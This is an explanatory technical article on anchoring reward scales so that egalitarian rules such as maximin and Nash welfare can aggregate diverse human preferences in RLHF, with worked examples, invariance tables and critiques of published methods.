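# Anchoring reward scales for egalitarian aggregation of human preferences

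## Background: reward models and egalitarian rules

Companies train language models partly on human judgements of what the models write. People disagree in these judgements, so developers must decide how to combine them. An egalitarian rule chooses the way of answering that makes the worst-off person's score as high as possible. To apply this rule, a developer must be able to tell whose score is lowest, which requires a scale that means the same thing for everyone. An anchor helps to provide that scale by giving everyone's scores a fixed reference point, such as a particular response or a described level of quality.

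### From comparisons to a policy

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) divides into three steps. First, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good examples of the task. This produces a starting policy, a function that assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Second, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers fit a reward model to these marks. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Third, developers adjust the policy so that it produces high-reward responses more often.

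Fitting a reward model requires an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y over y′) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′))

Here y and y′ are two responses to the same prompt, r(y) and r(y′) are their rewards, and P(y over y′) is the probability that a rater prefers the first. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), turns any number t into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The fitting procedure searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so the same difference gives the same prediction whether both responses are excellent or both are poor.

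When developers tune the policy, they maximise its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best policy in the idealised case. Each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr(y)), where r(y) is the response's reward and β sets how strongly the tuning favours high-reward responses. With β at 1, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7. With β at 5, the factor is about 148. A small error in the reward model can therefore greatly change what the system writes.

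### What happens when developers pool the comparisons

Developers usually pool all the raters' comparisons into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical review from 2026, states that this approach assumes all raters have the same underlying preferences and treats disagreement as noise. When raters actually want different things, the fitting procedure still returns one ranking, so it acts as a voting rule even if nobody intended it to.

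This rule is close to the Borda count, an election method from the eighteenth century. The Borda score of a response is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved for RLHF that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores. The mathematics is much older, and parts of it go back to Zermelo. Suppose the current rewards predict that a response wins 50% of its contests on average, but it wins 60% in the data. Raising its reward improves the fit until the predicted and actual win rates agree, so at the best fit they agree for every response. Since all responses face the same rivals, a response with a higher predicted win rate must have a higher reward. The rewards therefore rank responses in the order of their actual win rates.

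This holds exactly with unlimited data and a reward that can vary freely for each response. In real reward models, shared parameters link the scores of different responses. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a reward model restricted in this way may rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. Many developers also reduce the votes on each pair to a majority label before fitting. In the idealised case, this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests a response wins, and the data no longer record even a 49% minority on a pair.

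Borda is known as a consensus rule because it favours responses that many people find acceptable over those that divide opinion. It can still hide a minority because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also show, a response's Borda score is the average of its percentiles in each person's own ranking. A response that would be a disaster for someone enters that average as a low percentile, much like a response that this person merely finds dull.

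Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that when the information appears, 80 customers in 100 lose one point each and the other 20 gain ten points each. The gains total 200 points and the losses total 80. Yet customers prefer the answer without the information in four comparisons out of five, so training with a pooled reward model teaches the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that always caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too, a caution egalitarians should keep in mind.

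Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different tastes, training a single reward model on the pooled comparisons, and varying the size of the groups. With equal groups, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the first rose from 66.8% to 71.6%, while accuracy for the second fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

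Their remedy is to learn a separate reward for each group. The algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best explains that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then tunes one policy, at each round trying to raise the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy's answers to the untuned model's 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. For the policy trained on pooled data at ten to one, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used fifty prompts, with GPT-4 as both rater and judge, so it is weak evidence about real populations, but it is convincing enough as a demonstration that the method works on clearly separated groups.

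Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, propose the same two steps in general terms: first model how each evaluator would rate a response, then combine the predicted ratings with an openly stated rule. The choice of rule can change the outcome. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs each produce a different winner from the same ballots. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) apply this idea in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, where they train one policy that takes the user's group as an input. In their experiments, it reduced the welfare loss in every group they evaluated. They measure each group's loss against the best that group could have had, so they don't have to determine whether one group is worse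 off than another.

At every round, the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues finds the group with the lowest reward, which requires comparing numbers from separately fitted models. The Bradley–Terry formula does not guarantee that a reward of 1 means the same thing in each model.

### Five rules for combining scores

We write r_i(y) for the reward of response y to person i. Each rule below uses everyone's rewards for a response to rank it against the alternatives.

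The sum, or utilitarian, rule adds up individual rewards. *The Sign Estimator*, a 2025 paper on reward learning, justifies this rule with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's choices between gambles, and society's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

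Maximin ranks responses by the lowest reward anyone gets, min_i r_i(y). The usual argument for it, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is that an arrangement has to be acceptable to the person who does worst under it. Taken literally, the rule is wasteful. It treats the rewards (0, 100, 100) and (0, 0, 0) as equally good because the lowest reward in both is 0.

Leximin repairs this by comparing the lowest rewards first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. Its supporters value it because it keeps the absolute priority of the worst-off without giving up gains to others that don't harm the worst-off. Its critics object to that absolute priority. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), several people have a serious chronic illness, and one of them, Darsh, also gets headaches. A pill can either cure all the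 others or keep Darsh's headaches from becoming slightly worse. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, however many others there are.

Nash welfare is the product of people's rewards, each measured from a zero point. It is appealing because it favours broad approval over polarisation without giving anyone absolute priority. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. With two people, the rewards for each response sum to 4, but their products are 4 and 3. The rule makes sense only for rewards above zero, since the product of two negative rewards is positive.

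Prioritarian welfare is the sum of transformed rewards, g(r_1(y)) + … + g(r_n(y)), where g rises more and more slowly. Derek Parfit gave the rationale in a 1991 lecture: benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He used Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who can move to the suburbs, leaving a healthy child at 25 and a sick one at 9, or to the city, leaving them at 20 and 10. The suburbs have the higher total (34 against 30), but maximin selects the city because its minimum is higher (10 against 9). The prioritarian choice depends on g. With square roots, the suburbs still win (8.0 against 7.6). With the more concave g(r) = −1/r, the city wins narrowly (−0.150 against −0.151).

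Prioritarianism covers a wide range of views. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe a family of transformations, g(r) = −e^(−γr), which approaches the plain sum when γ is near zero and approximates maximin when γ is very large.

### Ana and Ben

A small example shows where these rules differ. Ana and Ben score three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt.

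| Response | Ana | Ben | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C have the same total score. B has the highest minimum score, so maximin and leximin both pick it. Nash welfare also picks B. A prioritarian rule that sums the square roots of the scores gives 1.4 for A, 2 for B and 1.4 for C, so it picks B too.

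Ana prefers A to B and B to C, and Ben has the reverse order, so every pair splits evenly when their comparisons are pooled. The reward model then gives all three responses the same reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. Two people who found A, B and C equally good would have produced the same pooled data. Halpern and colleagues cite two theoretical papers for the general point that, with one comparison per rater, no method can distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposite preferences, and so no method can implement an egalitarian rule that treats the two differently. If a third person with Ana's tastes joins, the pooled model ranks A first, but a rule that compares responses by their lowest score still favours B.

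All of this assumes that Ana's and Ben's numbers in the table are on the same scale. B wins under maximin because Ben's 0 for response A is lower than the 1 that he and Ana each give to B. But different numbers could fit the same comparisons.

### Unit, levels and zero

Two people's scales can have more than one thing in common, and it pays to keep three of them apart.

Scores have unit comparability if a one-point gain is equally large for everyone, whatever level each person starts from. Comparing responses by their total scores requires only unit comparability, because the result depends on whether Ana gains more than Ben loses when the system switches from one response to another.

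Scores can also have level comparability, which means that it is meaningful to say one person is better off than another. Maximin and leximin need this because they have to identify the worst-off person. A common unit does not provide it. A rise of one degree Celsius equals a rise of one kelvin, but 20°C is a mild day and 20 K is about −253°C. Level comparability does not require a common unit either, since a nurse may be sure that one patient is worse off than another without knowing by how much.

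The last is the zero point, a response or situation to which every person's scale gives the value zero. Nash welfare depends on it because moving the zero changes the products. Nash welfare does not need a common unit, since doubling all of Ben's scores doubles every product and does not change their order. Assigning 0 to the same response for everyone is a convention, and does not by itself mean that they are equally well off there.

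People's scales must have some element in common. Blackorby and Bossert set out the classic impossibility result, which descends from the economist Kenneth Arrow. If each person's scale can be stretched and shifted independently of everyone else's, a rule that ranks every possible set of scores and prefers any change that makes everybody better off cannot treat people impartially. If small changes in scores must also never cause jumps in the ranking, the only rules left are dictatorships, which follow one person's scores and ignore the rest. Whether well-being really is comparable between people is a separate question.

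A system builder first has to check which of the three (unit, levels, zero) the training data already fix and which the chosen rule requires. The builder then decides what would make two people's scores comparable and which reference response to score as zero. To measure the scores, the builder can ask raters for absolute ratings, which need correcting because people use rating scales differently. Raters can also state how much money a better response is worth to them, or place a response between two fixed outcomes by choosing among lotteries. A builder who has no anchor can rescale the scores statistically or use a rule that needs no comparison between people. The last step is to aggregate the scores and test the resulting policy.

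## Checking what the data fix and what the rule needs

A little algebra shows which parts of each person's scale pairwise comparisons leave open, and which of those parts each aggregation rule depends on.

### The constants that comparisons leave open

Let r_i(x, y) be person i's reward for response y to prompt x. Now add a number c_i(x) to all of this person's rewards for this prompt. The number may be different for every person and every prompt. The difference between two responses y and y′ becomes

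(r_i(x, y) + c_i(x)) − (r_i(x, y′) + c_i(x)) = r_i(x, y) − r_i(x, y′)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so the old and new rewards predict the same choices. No amount of comparison data can therefore reveal c_i(x), and statisticians call such a quantity unidentified.

The number of unknowns depends on where the builder takes the minimum. If the builder averages each person's rewards over all prompts and compares the averages, person i's average shifts by the average of the c_i(x), so one unknown number per person remains. If the builder instead looks for the worst-off person on each prompt separately, every c_i(x) matters. With 1,000 people and 10,000 prompts, that makes ten million unknowns instead of a thousand. Raters could also compare responses to different prompts, such as whether the tax answer was better than the recipe. This would relate one person's constants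 to each other, but not Ana's to Ben's.

Developers rarely notice the problem because it does no harm when there is only one reward model. In the idealised best policy described earlier, adding c to every reward multiplies every factor e^(βr) by e^(βc), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. Constants also cancel if the policy maximises the sum of several people's rewards. But if it maximises the minimum, a constant added to one person's rewards can change whose reward is lowest.

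A neural reward model returns a definite number for each response, but the general level of these numbers is arbitrary. The last layer typically adds a constant to the output. The comparison loss does not depend on this constant, so training leaves it near its starting value. The other layers can also shift the general level of the outputs, depending on their starting weights and the course of training. One group's model may therefore average 4 and another's −1 even if the two groups are equally satisfied.

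Under the usual definition, given in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), a model of preferences is identifiable if unlimited preferences generated by it are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. For one person choosing among responses to a prompt, a reward function with the wrong constant meets this standard because it has the same best response, but an egalitarian rule also needs the right constant.

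### The unit is the person's own choice noise

Comparisons give some information about the size of differences, because people choose more consistently when one response is much better than the other, but the size is measured in an unusual unit.

Suppose u_i(y) measures how good a response is for person i on a scale that everyone shares. When comparing two responses, the person perceives each u_i(y) with some random error and picks the one that seems better. With the standard assumption about the shape of the errors, the chance of picking y over y′ is

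P(y over y′) = sigmoid((u_i(y) − u_i(y′)) / τ_i)

where τ_i is the size of this person's errors, often called the temperature. A Bradley–Terry fit has no separate τ_i, so it recovers u_i/τ_i, up to a constant. If both u_i and τ_i double, the data look exactly the same. Knox and colleagues leave the temperature out of most of their analysis for this reason: scaling the rewards has the same effect, provided that choices have some randomness in them.

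One point of reward is therefore one unit of the rater's own noise. If y is better than y′ by the same amount for two raters, but the careful one picks y 95% of the time and the hurried one 73%, the fit puts y three points ahead for the careful rater and one point ahead for the hurried one. A rater who never wavers reveals the order of the options but not the distance between them. The fit then keeps improving as the lead grows, so the final lead depends on when the developer stops training or how strongly the training penalises large weights. Knox and colleagues list noiseless preferences among the cases where the common preference model, which compares summed rewards, may fail to identify the reward function.

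For groups, disagreement among members also counts as noise. If 73% of the members always prefer y and the other 27% always prefer y′, the group's reward model gives y a one-point lead over y′, even though every member is certain. A united group therefore gets larger rewards than a divided one whose members feel just as strongly.

A builder can decide to accept choice noise as the common unit, though this would be odd if the noise came from tiredness or a confusing interface. Somebody has to make this decision, because the fitting procedure cannot determine the common unit.

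### Ana and Ben rescored

Besides their earlier scores for responses A, B and C, Ana and Ben each give −1 to a fourth response, D, which is a curt refusal. D cannot be chosen and serves only as a reference response, a fixed baseline for measuring gains. A further rule, gain-based maximin, picks the response y whose smallest gain over the reference, min_i [r_i(y) − r_i(D)], is highest.

Now change Ben's scores twice. First add 3 to all of them, then multiply the results by 0.2.

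| Response | Ana | Ben | Ben, plus 3 | Ben, plus 3, then times 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| D (reference) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.4 |

The winners change even though every comparison stays the same. Ben still prefers C to B and B to A, and still picks C over B 73% of the time. In the last column, C leads B by only 0.2 for him, but if his noise is also 0.2, the ratio of lead to noise is still one.

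| Rule | Original scores | Ben plus 3 | Ben plus 3, then times 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | three-way tie | three-way tie | A |
| Maximin | B | A | B |
| Nash welfare | B | A | A |
| Gain-based maximin from D | B | B | C |

Adding 3 to Ben's scores makes him look well off under every option, so maximin selects Ana's favourite, A, with minimum scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Nash welfare also switches to A, with products of 6, 4 and 0. Multiplying Ben's new scores by 0.2 makes him look poor again, and maximin switches back to B, with minimums of 0.6, 0.8 and 0. Nash welfare still selects A because the multiplication shrinks every product by the same factor.

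Gain-based maximin is unaffected by the 3, which cancels when D's score is subtracted, but it does depend on the multiplier. Ben's gains over D shrink to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, all below Ana's gains of 3, 2 and 1, so he always gains least and the rule selects his favourite, C. With fitted rewards, this favours careless raters, because their noise makes their gains look small and the rule maximises the smallest gain.

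### Which changes each rule survives

*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) classifies welfare rules by which changes to people's scores must leave the ranking of options unchanged, a long-standing approach in economics. If two sets of scores fit the data equally well, a rule that ranks options differently under them depends on something nobody measured. In the table below, a and a_i are positive multipliers, b and b_i are constants, and a subscript i means the number may differ between people.

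| Rule | Changes that leave its ranking intact | What people's scales must share |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | r_i → a·r_i + b_i | the unit |
| Maximin and leximin | r_i → f(r_i), with one increasing function f for everyone | levels |
| Nash welfare | r_i → a_i·r_i | a meaningful zero |
| Prioritarian, power functions | r_i → a·r_i | the unit and a meaningful zero |
| Prioritarian, exponential functions | r_i → r_i + b | levels and the size of a point |
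| Gain-based maximin | r_i → a·r_i + b_i, applied to the reference too | the unit and a reference |
| Nash welfare of gains | r_i → a_i·r_i + b_i, applied to the reference too | a reference |

For the sum, the new total is a times the old total plus the sum of the b_i, which is the same for every response. For maximin and leximin, applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores preserves the order of all the scores, including ties, so the lowest score stays the lowest. For Nash welfare, rescaling multiplies every response's product by the same number, a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n.

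The power functions are g(r) = r^p/p with p below 1, or the logarithm when p is 0. Up to a constant factor, they include the square root and −1/r used earlier. Multiplying everyone's scores by a multiplies every total by a^p or, with the logarithm, adds the same amount to every total. Adding a constant to the scores has no such simple effect, so the power functions need a zero. The exponential functions g(r) = −e^(−γr) behave in the opposite way, since adding b to everyone's scores multiplies every total by e^(−γb). In gain-based maximin, b_i cancels when the reference's score is subtracted from the response's, and a factors out of the minimum. If the builder takes gains prompt by prompt, the constants c_i(x) cancel as well.

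The second row needs a qualification because a person's score for a policy is usually an average reward. Squaring positive rewards, for instance, keeps single responses in order but can reverse the order of two averages. If a builder transforms rewards before averaging them, maximin's choice is only sure to stay the same when the transformation multiplies everyone's rewards by the same positive number and adds the same constant.

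Comparisons determine neither a_i nor b_i, so Nash welfare of gains is the only rule in the table that can be used with comparisons alone. Shilov and colleagues use it for games in which players' payoffs are not comparable. They study the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare in the worst equilibrium. In their small example, tripling one player's payoffs does not change the equilibrium, but the ratio rises from 3/2 to 13/8 when welfare is the sum of payoffs. With Nash welfare, it stays at 9/4.

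However, the rule requires everyone to gain over the reference, because Nash welfare needs positive numbers. Shilov and colleagues assume that every outcome is better than getting nothing, which is reasonable when dividing resources. Assuming that every outcome beats the reference is less reasonable when the reference is a decent answer that some people would rather keep.

Approximations can also break the invariance. In *FairFRESH*, Sathvik, Bora and Tejaswini (2026) use learned scores to divide the food in a shared pantry among the members of a household. They prove that, of the sum, maximin and Nash rules, only the exact Nash rule is unaffected when members' scores are rescaled separately. But their program starts from empty bundles, where the Nash product is zero, so it adds a small number to each member's score. Because that number does not rescale with the scores, the invariance no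 longer holds exactly. In their tests, rescaling one member's scores changed at most 1.5% of the assignments.

### What the theorems rule out

The table shows which changes to the scores leave the rankings of particular rules the same. A line of theorems in welfare economics starts instead with the changes that must not affect the ranking, and finds every rule that meets this requirement. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, a review of this work by d'Aspremont and Gevers, treats such requirements as filters on the information that a rule may use. In the framework, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, a rule takes everybody's scores for all the options and returns a ranking.

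The impossibility result described earlier is Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem. It applies when each person's scale can be stretched and shifted separately, as scales from pairwise comparisons can be. Knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not help if these strengths cannot be compared between people. Blackorby and Bossert therefore consider richer information about well-being the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

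The next result assumes a common unit and separate constants. In 1977 d’Aspremont and Gevers proved that only the sum is left, for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It ranks every possible set of scores.
- It treats people impartially.
- It prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody.
- It ranks two options by people's scores for those two alone.

A proof sketch for two people shows why separate constants undermine egalitarian rules. Suppose the rule ranks A, with scores (2, 0) for Ana and Ben, above B, with scores (1, 1). By impartiality, it must also rank (0, 2) above (1, 1). Adding 1 to all of Ana's scores and subtracting 1 from all of Ben's is allowed and cannot change the ranking, so the rule must also rank (1, 1) above (2, 0). That puts B above A, a contradiction. Starting with B above A leads to a similar contradiction. A and B must therefore tie, as they do under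 the sum, so the rule cannot prefer the equal distribution.

Gain-based maximin is also unaffected by these changes, yet it prefers B, so it must violate one of the conditions. It violates the last one, because it uses a third response, the reference, to rank A against B. Shilov and colleagues allow this exception in their axioms by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on at most one reference outcome. The drawback is that the choice of reference matters. If A replaces D as the reference in the original table, gain-based maximin picks A, because any other response would be a loss for Ana.

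When levels are comparable but there is no common unit, Kevin Roberts showed in 1980 that, under similar conditions, an impartial rule has to follow one fixed position in the distribution, from the worst-off person to the best-off. Whichever option gives that position the higher score ranks higher. Maximin follows the lowest position. The 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers shows that if the rule must also disregard people whose scores are the same in both options, only leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off, remain. Any requirement to favour the worse-off in a conflict between two people then leaves only leximin.

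### Levels without a natural zero

Maximin needs scores that can be compared across people, but it doesn't need a natural zero, a point where a life or an answer has no value. Adding 3 to everyone's scores leaves the same person worst off and leads to the same choice. Nash welfare and the prioritarian power functions do need a meaningful zero. People often say that maximin needs one too, perhaps because they have carried the requirement over from those rules.

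Maximin requires the same score to mean the same level for everyone. One of two straightforward ways to achieve this is to use a common zero and a common unit. If two hikers set their altimeters to zero at the same car park and both count in metres, their readings are comparable. If one counts in feet, they can only tell who is above the car park and who is below it. Similarly, scores give comparable levels if they share a unit and are set to zero at a response where everyone is equally well off. If people are not equally well off at that response, the scores still give comparable gains, so the builder gets gain-based maximin instead.

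The other way is to use two anchors, a low one L and a high one H. Each anchor must stand for the same level for everyone, so that the distance between them is also the same. The builder then places every response between them:

s_i(y) = (r_i(y) − r_i(L)) / (r_i(H) − r_i(L))

Suppose Ben's original scale puts L at −2 and H at 3. Response A, which he scores at 0, is then at 2/5, or 0.4. After the two changes above, L is at 0.2, H at 1.2 and A at 0.6, and the formula again gives 0.4. Any constant cancels in both differences, and any multiplier cancels in the division. Two thresholds on a rating scale can serve as L and H in place of two responses, and range normalisation uses each person's own worst and best response. However, the formula works with any two points, whether or not they mean the same for Ana as for Ben.

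### How published methods handle the constants

Chakraborty and colleagues take the minimum over groups. To motivate separate reward models, they prove that the pooled model's parameters differ from those that would suit a particular group by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much its preferences differ from those of the other groups, and D bounds the size of the model's features. Pooling can therefore harm small groups with unusual tastes the most.

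Their experiments fit this. In one, 80% of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. A small language model, GPT-2, tuned on the pooled comparisons, wrote positive reviews that ran long, while the version tuned for the lowest-scoring group wrote reviews that were both positive and fairly short. In the larger experiments, the clustering step sorted all 60 simulated training raters correctly after four rounds. The tuned model then beat the untuned one in the eyes of groups with directly opposed tastes:

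| Tastes of the two groups | Egalitarian tuning | Pooled tuning at ten to one |
|---|---|---|
| Concise / very informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The paper describes no step that centres or rescales the group rewards before the algorithm picks the group with the lowest average. If one group's model returned numbers five points higher than the other's, the algorithm would optimise only the other group's reward until the gap closed. This doesn't seem to have happened to such a degree, since both groups ended above 50%. The setting was favourable, because the two groups were equally large and GPT-4 played all the raters, so the groups' choice noise was probably similar. Choice noise may differ more between real groups.

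Chakraborty and colleagues judge their final policy by how often each group prefers it to the untuned model, so they already measure progress from a reference. They could have done something similar in training by subtracting the untuned model's average reward from each group's average before taking the minimum. This simple change would cancel the constants, although each group's gains would still be in units of its own noise.

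Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a reward function for each person and combine them with a family of rules:

Agg_α(r) = (1/α) log((e^(αr_1) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N)

At α = 0 the formula becomes the plain average, and as α falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For negative α, the formula ranks options as the exponential prioritarian rule does with γ = −α. Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms. One of these, translation independence, requires the ranking to stay the same when the same constant is added to all the rewards. They contrast it with scale independence, which requires the ranking to stay the same when all the rewards are multiplied by a common factor, and which leads to the power functions instead.

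Their formal statement of the axiom lets c be a list with a different constant for each person. That version fails for every α except 0. In the example of Ana and Ben with α = −1, the response with the smaller total of e^(−r) wins. The total is 1.14 for A and 0.74 for B, so B wins. After adding 3 to Ben's scores only, the totals are 0.19 and 0.39, so A wins. The exponential rules do satisfy the axiom when everyone gets the same constant.

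The training objective used by Park and colleagues has the same gap. When they train a policy for one person, they subtract the average reward of a reference distribution, which removes that person's constant. When they train one policy for everybody, they first aggregate the rewards and then subtract the reference value of the aggregate. This removes a constant that everyone shares, but constants that differ between people have already affected the result.

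A theorem in the same paper links this family to a second kind of data, in which each rater spreads 100% over the possible answers instead of choosing one. According to the theorem, aggregating these percentages with a matching formula gives the same result as aggregating rewards, provided that all raters have the same bound on their rewards. The proof writes each person's reward as the logarithm of the percentage minus a constant C_i, and then sets all the C_i equal, but a common bound does not guarantee that they are equal. Someone with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and someone with rewards of 2, 0 and 0 have the same highest and lowest reward, but the sizes of their constants are 2.41 and 2.24. The equivalence therefore depends on an added assumption about the offset of each person's reward scale.

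Park and colleagues also show how a rater can exploit the minimum rule with such data. Suppose one rater gives the first of two answers 60% and all the others give it 20%. The rule takes the lowest percentage for each answer (20% and 40%) and rescales them to sum to one, so the first answer gets a third. If the first rater exaggerates to 87%, that answer gets about 60%, the share the rater wanted. Park and colleagues propose charging raters for the effect of their reports on others, a method from auction theory that makes honesty the best strategy.

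Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, are the most explicit about the constant. They model the reward of party m, which can be a person or a group, as

R_m(x, y) = θ_m · φ(x, y) + C_0

The features φ(x, y) are a list of numbers describing the prompt and response, θ_m is party m's list of weights, and C_0 is a constant that all parties share. The method estimates all the θ_m together, assuming they share a simple structure, and works out which values remain plausible given the data. It then picks the policy with the highest welfare under the least favourable plausible values. Zhong and colleagues prove that the loss from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, at the same rate for the sum, maximin and Nash rules. In a simulation with 24 parties, their method came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than pooled models or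 separate fits did.

C_0 cancels from every comparison. It keeps all rewards positive so that products make sense. Zhong and colleagues remark that different choices of C_0 may lead to different policies, so all their guarantees hold only for the value chosen. The caution about the plausible values does not help here, because it deals with sampling error, while C_0 is chosen by the builder and does not change with more data.

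The invariance table shows that this affects only Nash welfare among their three rules, because adding the same constant to everybody's rewards doesn't change how the sum or maximin ranks options. For example, one response might be worth 6 and 1 to two people, and another worth 3 to both. The products are 6 and 9, so the second response ranks higher. Adding a C_0 of 10 to all the rewards makes the products 176 and 169, so the first ranks higher. The ranking switches at C_0 = 3. As C_0 grows, Nash welfare ranks options more and more like the sum, so a builder who picks a large constant to be safe loses much of the priority the rule gives the worse-off.

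A less visible problem in this model is that maximin's choice can change when the same list of numbers v is added to the features of every response. The differences between responses and the estimated weights stay the same, but party m's rewards all move by θ_m · v, a different constant for each party. Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 0 and −1 for responses A, B and C, and that Ana's weight on it is 1 and Ben's is −1. Maximin picks B. If the same feature is recorded as 3, 2 and 1, Ana's rewards become 3, 2 and 1, Ben's become −3, −2 and −1, and maximin picks C, whatever the value of C_0. Centring the features, a routine step in machine learning, can therefore change whom the system treats as worst off. The model of Park and colleagues, which also multiplies features by personal weights, has the same weakness.

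The simulation by Zhong and colleagues provides the data needed to avoid this. Every party compares each of eight responses with the same ninth response in every situation, so the data fix each party's gains over the ninth, in units of that party's own noise. Measuring rewards relative to the ninth response would remove both C_0 and v.

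## Deciding what makes two people's scores comparable

Any two anchors will put Ana's and Ben's scores on a common scale, but comparisons between the scores are correct only if Ana and Ben are equally well off at each anchor, or if there is a good reason to treat them as if they were. "Equally well off" can mean several things, so the builder has to choose a meaning first.

The builder has to decide what makes scores comparable before anyone collects data, because a rating of how well a response fits someone's taste cannot later be converted into a rating of how much its flaws hurt them. Deciding early also reduces the risk of favouritism. In the earlier example, adding 3 to Ben's scores changed the maximin choice from B to A, so a builder who has already seen the scores can choose the winner by choosing the anchor.

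### Three things the scale could measure

Suppose an assistant gives three tenants the same short, plain answer about a rent increase. Ana, a lawyer, wanted a long answer with citations. She ranks this one last of ten possible answers, though she can find the citations herself in a few minutes. Ben ranks it first, but he is seriously ill and about to lose his home. Chloe ranks it fourth because it leaves out a deadline that applies only to her kind of lease, and missing the deadline will cost her a month's rent. One more sentence would have prevented this without making the answer worse for the others. Ana's favourite answer would have been unreadable for Ben and Chloe.

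Ana is worst off if the scale measures how far the answer satisfies people's preferences, Ben if it measures well-being (how well a person's life is going), and Chloe if it measures the strength of a person's complaint. A complaint here is an objection to the answer, and it is stronger the more the person loses and the less others would have had to give up to avoid that loss. Maximin would add citations for Ana, keep the answer as it is for Ben, or add a sentence for Chloe.

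Preference satisfaction is closest to the data developers already have, but it ignores the stakes. Calling Ana worst off also assumes that "last of ten" is the same level for everyone, which is already a comparison between people. Well-being captures the stakes, but most of it lies outside the assistant's control. If Ben's life goes worst whatever the assistant writes, maximin serves Ben alone. Complaints depend on what the assistant could have done differently, which seems the right focus for judging an assistant. But a complaint's strength also depends on burdens on others, so the scores already include some of the weighing that the aggregation rule was supposed to do.

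Philosophers also disagree about what well-being is. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes three families of theories. Hedonists identify well-being with pleasure, and objective-list theorists identify it with goods such as friendship and understanding. Preference theorists say that a person's life goes better the more it satisfies their preferences, counting only preferences that concern their own life and that they would keep if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Hedonists can compare two people's brain states and objective-list theorists can compare their circumstances, but preference theorists have only a separate ranking for each person. Preference theories therefore provide the least basis for judging who is worse off, although they are the closest of the three to RLHF data.

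### Robbins and the charge of value judgement

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the classic reason for thinking that no data can settle such comparisons. Ana and Ben cannot look into each other's minds, so nothing they observe shows whose satisfaction is greater. Anyone who compares their satisfaction adds a value judgement. People often take Robbins to have called comparisons meaningless, but an article in Mises Wire disputes that reading. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". He objected to presenting the comparisons as science but did not ask governments to stop making them.

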